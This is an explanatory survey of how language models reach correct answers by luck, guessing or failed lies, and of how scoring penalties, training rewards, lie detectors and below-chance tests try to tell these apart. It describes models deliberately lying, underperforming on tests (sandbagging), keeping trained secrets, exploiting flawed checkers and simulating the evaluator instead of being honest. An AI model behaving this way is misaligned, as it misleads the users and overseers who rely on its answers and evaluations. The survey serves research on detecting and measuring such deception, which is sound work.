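Suppose a model thinks its best answer has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong marking, that answer scores p on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best policy under such marking, whatever the model believes about the question. They assume that the model knows the marking scheme and that "I don't know" is not the correct answer.

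If Model B answered "I don't know" to the 200 questions where it guesses, it would make 100 fewer errors, but its score would fall from 62% to 52%.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive helps explain why models still invent facts after the later stages of training, even though developers use those stages partly to reduce such errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so under right-or-wrong marking a guess still scores higher on average than declining to answer.

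They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies on a ten-point scale. Its guidelines suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer could score higher than admitting ignorance. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this work for general readers, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but models can still avoid inventing answers by abstaining.

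### Setting a penalty for errors

Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and an abstention earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is positive when p > λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, a tester sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

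λ = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) The usual correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests uses t = 1/m, so a random guess among m options breaks even on average.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. A correct answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one scores −τ, so the expected score is p − τ. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85.

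Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the threshold in the instructions for each question, and to add it to the benchmarks that developers already care about. If the threshold is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to match, so a cautious model will score better under some penalties and a bolder one under others. Stating the threshold could let a single model score best under all of them by changing how readily it answers.

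Penalties for wrong answers also increase the number of points a model loses by lying. On a yes-or-no question, a model whose beliefs are right with probability a scores an average of (1 + λ)(2a − 1) points less when it lies than when it answers honestly, where λ is the penalty. For Model A, with a = 0.8, the loss is 0.6 points under right-or-wrong marking and 2.4 points with a penalty of 3.

### What happens when a benchmark penalises errors

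Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions across fields such as law, health and software engineering. They told the models to answer only if confident, and scored them by

100 × (correct − incorrect)/(all questions).

This is a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 50%. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

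The penalty changed the order of the models. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% versus 36%), but it also answered more incorrectly (about 49% versus about 31%). Claude had the top score, 4.8, and GPT-5 scored about −10.

Scores are much higher on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, even though that version dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The table adds a heavier penalty for comparison, and some of its figures are calculated from the published ones.

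| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 either knows more of the answers or guesses more of them, and the figures don't show which. It scores 9 points higher than the other model with no penalty for wrong answers, but 43 points lower with a penalty of 3. Which model is the better choice depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

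Right-or-wrong marking remains common. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index of nine tests. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy alone and 5% for avoiding wrong answers. HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, makes up another 10%. It gives one mark for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a wrong guess scores the same as no answer.

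A separate legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, gives no credit for work that contains a serious invented claim, even if it meets every other requirement. Its graders look for such claims by comparing the work with the source documents, so they might catch some unsupported statements that happen to be true.

### Whether models follow the threshold

A penalty can discourage guessing only if the model responds to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models, using short factual questions and stating the threshold t in the prompt. Moon's scoring rule gave t for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering is again worthwhile only when p is above t.

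At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, and without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. On between 1% and 40% of questions, depending on the model, the models made decisions that no model with fixed beliefs could make while following the rule, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

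The models might have been unable to judge their own chances of being right. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. In some families, larger models responded more to the threshold. Two of the additional models that Moon tested seemed to apply the rule when told the probability, but they barely adjusted their abstentions when they had to rely on their own confidence.

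Moon's results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Moon reports that four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues later tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. But all four scored worse at the 75% and 90% thresholds than a model that always abstains.

Testers can also decide for the model whether to give an answer. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was correct, converted that judgment into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. The models answered 46% of questions at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method needs suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon took them from one trivia collection and applied the result to another with more obscure subjects, the models did worse at the 75% threshold than if they had always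 abstained.

### What a penalty leaves in place

Suppose each wrong answer loses 3 points, and both models in the 1,000-question example therefore abstain on all 200 questions where they have no belief. Each now has 520 correct answers and 280 wrong ones, so both scores rise from −520 to −320 and the models are still tied. Abstaining removes each model's 100 lucky guesses, but Model A's 40 failed lies still earn one point each.

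Deducting one point for a wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience does, wouldn't remove even the guesses here, because a 50/50 guess on a yes-or-no question has an expected score of zero, the same as abstaining. The penalty works better on open questions, where a blind guess is almost always wrong. Whatever the penalty, a model that keeps guessing gets full marks each time it is lucky. Penalties change how often guessing or lying raises the expected score, and therefore how many accidental truths a model adapted to the scoring produces, but they don't help a grader recognise the ones that remain.

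### Perfect feedback does not guarantee honesty

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty to some extent. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the speaker considers most probable, and they point out that a speaker rewarded for true answers does best by giving that answer. For example, a referee who trusts his linesmen, and is rewarded for each call that a perfect video check later confirms, does best by following them, even though they are occasionally wrong.

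Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide completely for a speaker with enough information and capability. They measure capability by regret, the reward a speaker loses compared with the best possible policy. This regret has to stay below some limit however the environment changes.

The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent with low regret across all such changes must have a nearly correct model of its environment. The errors in its probabilities shrink in proportion to its regret. Once these errors are small enough, the agent gives the true answer a probability above one half, so the true answer is its best guess.

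The simple strategy of rewarding a system for true answers until it is very capable can fail to make it honest. Friedl and colleagues' main result is that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

Their example is a model that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The argument runs as follows:

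1. The engineer rewards the model when its answer matches the engineer's own best judgment. In training, that judgment is always right.
2. Two different goals would therefore earn full reward. One is to say whether the code is correct, and the other is to say what the engineer will conclude.
3. Some code outside the training set contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The two goals require different answers there.
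4. If the training process has no preference between models that perform perfectly in training, it may produce a model with either goal.

Friedl and colleagues call a model with the second goal an evaluation simulator. It will say the subtly broken code is correct while believing the code is broken. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, a model can earn full reward only by repeating them, so every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes, which the model can't predict, may leave the incentive to be honest intact.

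In training, an evaluation simulator doesn't have to say anything it believes is false. If it knows the code is correct and expects the engineer to agree, its statement matches both its belief and the truth. Comparing S, B and T therefore can't distinguish it from an honest model, just as it can't distinguish the indifferent shop assistant from an honest one.

A less capable simulator would also produce accidental truths. Suppose it wrongly thinks it has spotted a bug but expects the engineer to miss it, and so calls the code correct. The engineer agrees, the code really is correct, and the model earns its reward for a statement it believed was false. (What such rewards do to a model over many rounds of training is a separate question.)

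The theorem depends on several assumptions. One is that the evaluator can make mistakes in at least one situation outside training, which seems safe to assume of any human or automated grader. Another is that, for all the developers know, the training process could produce any of the agents that do perfectly in training. This is the easiest assumption to challenge, because real training methods may favour some solutions over others, perhaps simpler ones. If developers knew that their method favoured honest agents, the theorem wouldn't apply.

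The formal setting is also simpler than real conversation. Questions are only about the values of variables, and the developers and the agent share a list of variables and understand each question the same way. Friedl and colleagues note that without these assumptions, honesty could be hard even to define, since a question might refer to something missing from the agent's picture of the world.

The theorem shows that a dishonest outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't cover training that uses more than a model's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on the model's internal workings as one research direction.

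### The case for marking answers alone

Answer-only grading takes little work once an answer key exists. A program or another model can mark thousands of replies without putting further questions to the tested model, whereas MASK requires at least three more questions about each proposition to establish what the model believes.

It is also more objective than the alternatives, although the results are only as good as the key. People who disagree about whether language models have beliefs can still agree on how many questions a model got right. Moon's study gives some idea of the difference in reliability. Two language models that served as graders agreed on correctness for 98.2% of the replies that both treated as attempts to answer. But when Moon switched to a simple text-matching grader, two of the three main findings about how well the models' decisions fitted their own confidence changed,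 while the other main findings held. (The text-matching grader was also the least accurate of the three when Moon checked them against labels made by hand.)

For many purposes, users only need a correct answer. Someone baking a cake wants the right oven temperature and has little need to know what the model believed. If users ask the same kinds of questions as the test, in the same circumstances, Model A and Model B will each answer correctly 62% of the time.

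Accuracy scores can also help developers select against dishonest models without detecting any lies. Lying lowers Model A's accuracy by 12 percentage points, so a developer who compared it with an honest version would choose the honest one on score alone. This works whenever a model's beliefs are more accurate than chance and the test gives it the same reasons to lie as real use does.

That last condition is hard to check from the score. If customers gave Model A stronger reasons to lie than the test did, and it lied on half of the questions it had beliefs about, its accuracy would fall to 50%, while Model B's would stay at 62%.

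## What happens when training rewards lucky answers

Developers use answer-only grading to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a standard way to train models on mathematics and code, a model writes several responses to each question. A program checks only the final answers, and training makes the responses with correct answers more likely, including those that were right by luck.

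### How the reward works

Suppose a model has to simplify the fraction 16/64 and writes four responses.

| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | divides both numbers by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| B | strikes out the 6 in both numbers | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| C | subtracts 10 from both numbers | 1/9 | 0 | −1 |
| D | divides 64 by 16 and gets 3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Response B is a flawed positive, a correct final answer with faulty reasoning. Striking out the shared digit happens to work for 16/64, but it would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2.

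The last column uses the formula from Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update raises the probability of the words in a response if the response's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. It reinforces responses A and B equally, and gives B's bad step as much credit as its answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the method doesn't assess individual steps.

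Training reinforces a correct response more strongly when fewer responses to the same question are correct. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, compared with about 0.4 for each correct response when seven in eight succeed. Training can therefore reinforce a lucky guess on a question too hard for the model more strongly than a sound solution to an easy one. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

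A flawed positive can be sincere. The model may think that striking out the 6s is a legitimate method and so believe its answer, like the model that learned 350°F from a potato recipe, but its reasoning reaches the truth only by accident. Other flawed positives are lucky guesses with plausible steps written to support them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this training encourages models to guess an answer and then check whether it fits, because giving up never earns a reward.

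Failed lies and contradicted answers also earn the reward. If a model has the wrong belief about a yes-or-no question, only a lie or a guess can earn it. The update then makes the correct word more likely, which could happen because the model's belief changes or because the model learns to contradict its belief. The studies below examined reasoning or code and did not measure belief, so they can't show which is more common.

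### How common flawed positives are

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a language model to check the reasoning behind correct answers to mathematics questions. Flawed positives, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, made up 20 to 40% of the correct answers from three models before the researchers trained them.

To simulate how the share of flawed positives changes as a model learns, they grouped questions by how often a model answered them correctly, using the questions it rarely got right to represent early training. Flawed positives were most common on those questions and much less common on questions it usually got right. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share stayed near 30% throughout, even as accuracy rose.

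The type of question also matters. After ordinary training, a 32-billion-parameter model used flawed reasoning in 15.5% of its correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and in 45.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, which makes correct answers much easier to guess. People who read 20 correct answers from each test found flawed reasoning in four from AIME and ten from GPQA-Diamond.

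### Whether the reward favours sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers improves reasoning anyway. Let p be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With a large group of responses, the average advantages are

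sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
flawed: −p(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, sound reasoning gains on average and flawed reasoning loses.

For example, if p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the averages are +0.84 and −0.36. A flawed response that reaches the right answer still gets +1.04, but most flawed responses reach a wrong answer and get −0.96.

The proof treats all flawed reasoning as a single group, but training can still reinforce a particular shortcut within that group. A shortcut that gives the right answer with probability γ has an average advantage of (γ − μ)/σ, where μ is the model's overall success rate on the question. In the example μ is 0.48, so training would reinforce a shortcut that succeeds 70% of the time even as flawed reasoning overall became less common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could reinforce a bias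 that gives the right answer by coincidence.

A test of the theory compared a model before and after this training. When only the answer had to be correct, the original model caught up if given enough attempts. A stricter measure also required correct reasoning, as judged by a second language model that checked each response several times. On this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on two mathematics competitions, even with 1,024 attempts per question. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets of questions, and it had none on a set with many physics problems.

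They also ran the training themselves and found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. But on easier questions, accuracy approached 100% while a substantial fraction of responses still had flawed reasoning. We would expect this from the formula for the advantage, because once every response earns the reward, training no longer pushes the model to fix the remaining flaws.

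The rising share conflicts with the constant 30% that Ding and colleagues found. Both groups trained on similar mathematics questions but used different models and automated judges, either of which could explain the discrepancy. If the 30% figure is right, the shortcuts must have improved. If accuracy had doubled while the flawed share stayed the same, the number of flawed positives would also have doubled. If sound reasoning had also become more common, as the theorem predicts, there would have been fewer flawed attempts, and each would have been more than twice as likely to succeed.

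Chess allows a test without a language model as judge, because a chess program can check each claim. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, taught models to analyse several candidate moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and choose one. They then compared two kinds of reward. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Before rewards | Reward for the move only | Reward for the move and checked claims |
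|---|---|---|---|
| Found the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in claimed win rates | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Chose the move its own analysis rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

When training rewarded only the move, accuracy more than doubled, but the written analysis got worse. In more than a quarter of positions, the model chose a move other than the one it had rated highest. If that move was correct, it contradicted the model's analysis.

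A model's written reasoning may not have produced its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. After training with answer-only rewards, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. In such cases, we can learn little about how the model found its answer from a flaw in its written reasoning.

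### When the checker accepts wrong code

In programming, a response can also be lucky because the tests miss its bugs. Such a program is wrong, unlike a flawed positive, which has a correct answer. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this in an experiment and fixed the main analyses in advance. Zhang trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python exercises, rewarding some for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and others for passing a separate set of about 105.

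The copies with weak tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward, but on new exercises they ended only 0.20 points behind the others (upper confidence limit 0.75). Zhang then audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set of tests. About 48% were wrong (confidence interval 36% to 61%). The rest had failed for reasons such as defects in the extra tests.

The models don't seem to have learned to seek these false rewards. Wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded responses throughout training, and untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The exercise with the largest number of wrong programs had 55, all different, so the model was not repeating one trick. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it new ones.

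That explanation comes from exploratory analysis. A preregistered follow-up with two other small models found no growth in false rewards over 800 training steps, twice the original length. But for one of the models, the test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

Other checker errors do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to the checking of arithmetic answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing "python" left the model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find and reproduce the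 error.

### Stepping stones or fixed habits

Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives are both a useful stage in learning and a habit that training makes permanent. When they treated flawed positives as wrong answers from the start, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. This suggests that flawed positives help a model that can't yet produce many sound solutions, but that continuing to reward them holds it back.

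Wen and colleagues found a steady rise in sound reasoning, which supports the stepping-stone view, but only for mathematics and a few models. Zhang's results show that false rewards need not grow, but they cover only wrong code from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In chess, however, reasoning got worse under answer-only rewards, and Kim and colleagues found the same in school mathematics. The "python" experiment shows how firmly a model can learn a habit, though the researchers had planted an error that was easy to exploit.

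Differences in how reliable the shortcut is may explain much of this disagreement. Training reinforces a shortcut that works 40% of the time while the model averages 20% on a question, then discourages it once the average reaches 60%. A shortcut that works on nearly every training question never falls below the average. For example, striking out the shared digit gives the right answer for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so training a model on only those four fractions would not discourage the shortcut.

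### Penalising flawed positives

To fix this, Ding and colleagues give a sound correct answer a reward of 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. In the fraction example, response B would still get a small positive push of 0.30, because two of the other responses are wrong. If response D had been sound, B's push would be −0.30. The scheme therefore discourages flawed positives only when sound answers outnumber wrong ones.

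They trained a four-billion-parameter model to detect the flaws. Adding it to the training of the 32-billion-parameter model had these effects:

| Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Flawed share without penalty | Flawed share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

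The penalty worked least well on the multiple-choice test, where flawed positives were most common. In a smaller model, the standard penalty raised performance from 32.1 to 36.8, and a version that started penalizing flawed positives earlier raised it to 39.6. This suggests models may not need to rely on flawed positives for long.

A judge detects flaws more easily when it has more than the final answer to compare with. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge a full reference solution and trained an eight-billion-parameter model to perform about as well as a 32-billion-parameter one. It also gave the model reports on its mistakes and let it try again, so better judging explains only part of the gain.

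Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the observations available during ordinary training are generally not enough to identify the errors a checker accepts, so some outside information seems necessary. In their experiments, auditing some of the responses reduced those errors and increased the number of correct responses.

### Rewarding checked steps

Kim and colleagues' chess reward improved the analysis without reducing accuracy, but it relied on a chess program that could check every claim. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a proof checker in a similar way for logic puzzles. For three models, average scores were 1.83%, 6.39% and 5.00% higher than those of the best alternatives. The system could also repair failed proofs during the test, which may explain some of the improvement.

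Most subjects have no such checker, so developers often use another language model to score the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these scorers can be biased and that models can learn to exploit them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of the reward a model had gained disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses, which means much of the gain came from style. In another, using a step scorer to judge whole answers reduced a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%.

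Even accurate checking can backfire if the reward is poorly designed. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about, which made its reasoning less complete.

Yu and colleagues instead rewarded reasoning that influenced the answer and was clear enough for another model to reach the same answer from it. Training this way matched the accuracy of ordinary training and made the reasoning more informative. But neither condition requires the reasoning to be valid. Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s could satisfy both, because the step determines the model's answer and another model can easily follow it.

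## Tests that separate accidental truths from honest ones

A tester needs evidence beyond the answer to separate accidental truths from honest ones. This evidence can be the model's answers in other situations, its written reasoning, its activations, or a proof that anyone can check. Each kind of evidence reveals some accidental truths but not others.

| Test | Lucky guess | Contradicted answer | Failed lie |
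|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reword the question | often | rarely | no |
| Ask without the motive to lie | often | rarely | yes, if the belief stays the same |
| Run a lie detector | no | possibly | possibly |
| Look for a score below chance | no | no | only as a pattern over many answers |
| Check a proof | if the guess has no valid proof | no | no |

### Asking again

The easiest test is to ask a question several times, in different neutral wordings, and count how often the answers agree. If a model guesses evenly among three oven temperatures, five answers will all match only once in 81 tries on average. Guessing is harder to detect when the model has a weak preference. A model that favours one of two answers by 70% to 30% will give five matching answers about 17% of the time, and the tester would then mistake a guess for a settled belief.

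These figures assume that the answers are independent. If the tester has turned off the model's randomness, repeating a question produces the same answer, so only rewording it can expose a guess. On multiple-choice questions, the tester should also shuffle the options, because a model biased toward one position may otherwise choose the same letter every time.

Repeating a question doesn't expose a lie while the motive for it remains. The saboteur will recommend 350°F however the question is worded, as long as it has instructions to spoil the cake. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind accept that consistent answers across rewordings are often enough to establish a belief. But if a model is keeping up a lie, its answers to the tester may be part of it, and the tester has to infer the belief from what the model says elsewhere.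 A model can also repeat a stock phrase across rewordings, so the smart-oven task is a better test for contradicted answers.

### Removing the motive to lie

Neutral belief elicitation, which MASK uses, can expose a failed lie. If a model told to spoil a cake gives the correct oven temperature, 350°F, but answers 450°F after the tester deletes that instruction, its first answer seems to have contradicted its belief.

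This comparison works only if the model held the same belief in both conversations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that a prompt can change the belief. They used a system prompt to tell Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. A tester who compared its answers with and without the prompt would conclude that Gemini was lying about its identity. But the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim without convincing evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. Gemini gave up the claim much more easily when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They concluded that the original prompt had changed what Gemini believed, which would make its answer honest.

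A model may also treat a prompt as role-play. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent guards classified documents, and the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered like a character in a story, narrating how it snapped to attention and spoke in a steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but the model may have been writing fiction. Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt. When the researchers asked it to guess who would write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

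Even an intentional falsehood may not be an attempt to deceive. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so deliberately. Someone who recorded only the letter would count the answer as a lie, even though the model had immediately disclosed that it was wrong.

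A true statement that contradicts a model's neutral answer may be a failed lie, a change of belief or role-play. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend changing details of the situation and observing how the model's behaviour changes. They compare this to studying a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Observing how it reacts to an obviously sceptical owner would help distinguish between these explanations.

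For the cake saboteur, a tester could add that this user always sets the oven 100°F higher than the recipe says. A model that believes 450°F is correct and wants to ruin the cake should now avoid saying 350°F, since the user would then bake at 450°F. A model that repeats a learned response would still say 350°F. However, a model playing a clever villain might also adapt, so this test is better at distinguishing planning from habit than lying from fiction.

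Smith, Chughtai and Nanda trace the difficulty to how we infer beliefs from actions. If a hungry animal walks past a box of food, we can infer that it doesn't know what is inside, because we know it wants to eat. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. Agents offer better evidence than chatbots because they can act against their own words. If an agent recommended 350°F to a user and then set its own oven to 450°F, its behaviour would support the neutral answer.

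### How well lie detectors work

A lie detector estimates from the model's reasoning, activations or output probabilities whether it lied. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared four:

- **Chain-of-thought judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's reasoning and reply, without the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
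- **Apollo probe:** a classifier scores the model's activations across the reply and averages the results.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** the tester asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and a classifier uses the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- **Unrelated Questions:** the tester asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the statement, and a classifier looks for patterns in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

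The researchers set the cut-off for each of the last three so that it flagged 1% of a set of ordinary replies.

The first test of the detectors used trivia questions that 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered under prompts to lie or to be honest. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge scored 0.99 on Kimi-K2.5, which writes out its reasoning, but only 0.53 on Llama-3.3-70B, where it had little more than the answer to read.

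A system prompt is a simple way to make a model lie, but a model that learned to deceive during training might lie differently. So the researchers trained 13 models to keep secrets, starting from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some models deliberately failed maths questions in English but not in other languages. Others invented citations when asked about AI safety. The researchers told a base model to act out each behaviour, edited the transcripts, and trained the model on them without the instructions. They then asked each model about its own secret and about behaviours it didn't have.

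| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95 | 0.82 |

These are median balanced accuracies, though the study doesn't call the judge's 0.82 a median. The judge's 0.95 is calculated from the results for individual models. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's success rates on lies and on honest statements, so 0.5 is chance. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest statements would catch 71% of lies if it scored 0.85, 31% if it scored 0.65, and 5% if it scored 0.52.

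Training was not the only reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide a belief about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still scored about 0.5. Both seem unable to detect this kind of lie, whether it comes from prompting or training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did cause its decline.

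The Apollo probe's results also depend on its cut-off. On the trained models, the probe had an AUC of 0.75, so its scores carried some information, but the cut-off set from ordinary replies made poor use of it. Cooney and colleagues also found an apparent error in how the probe's original code set its cut-off. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught in one test from 96% to 73.2%.

### Why the judge had an advantage

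To test a lie detector, researchers need lies they can identify without it. Cooney and colleagues identified lies mainly by reading the trained models' reasoning, and they discarded responses whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. The remaining lies therefore came with written evidence of the belief, which the judge could read but the other detectors could not. Lies that left no trace in the reasoning would have been harder for the judge to catch, but the filter would have removed them.

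The training had also taught the models to write this reasoning, so it might not have reflected the computation behind their answers. The researchers also tested some models on new tasks that drew on the hidden belief indirectly, such as a French translation in which a verb's form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models applied their trained assumption in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The models that failed English maths questions reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new ones. These results support the view that the models held the beliefs, but they don't remove the judge's advantage in the main comparison.

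Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity that affects any such test. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method already catches. Asking the model to confess does not solve this problem, because models can confess falsely. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained it to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. The two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

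The results also provide little evidence about failed lies, because the filter on the trivia questions left only false lies. Even a detector that handled failed lies equally well would struggle because they are rare. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 true statements are failed lies, and a detector catches 71% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 7 failed lies and 10 other true statements, so most of its flags will be wrong. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but might still help as one part of a wider investigation.

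### Scores below chance

Someone has to know the right answers to avoid them consistently. Psychologists use this principle to identify people who fake memory problems. On 100 questions with two options each, someone who guesses at random has about a 0.2% chance of scoring 35 or less. A score that low suggests the person knew many of the answers and avoided them.

The same reasoning applies to a model that deliberately fails a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If it always picks at random from the options it believes are wrong, its score is the failed-lie rate from earlier:

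(1 − a)/(m − 1).

If a model avoids the answer it believes is correct and picks at random among the others, its expected score on a multiple-choice test is (1 − a)/(m − 1), where a is the share of its beliefs that are correct and m is the number of options. This score is below the chance level of 1/m whenever the model's beliefs are better than random. With ten options and a = 0.55, the model scores 5%, half of what guessing would produce. The low score reveals the avoidance, and the answers the model still gets right are accidental because they occur only when its belief is wrong.

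Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, looked for this pattern in three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). Each model was told to underperform deliberately, then answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

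Qwen and Phi largely ignored a general instruction to do badly. Llama followed it, but by favouring certain positions, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, wherever the right answer was. When Cacioli instead asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's scores fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%, while Llama's stayed above chance. Qwen and Phi could therefore avoid right answers, but the general instruction didn't lead them to do it.

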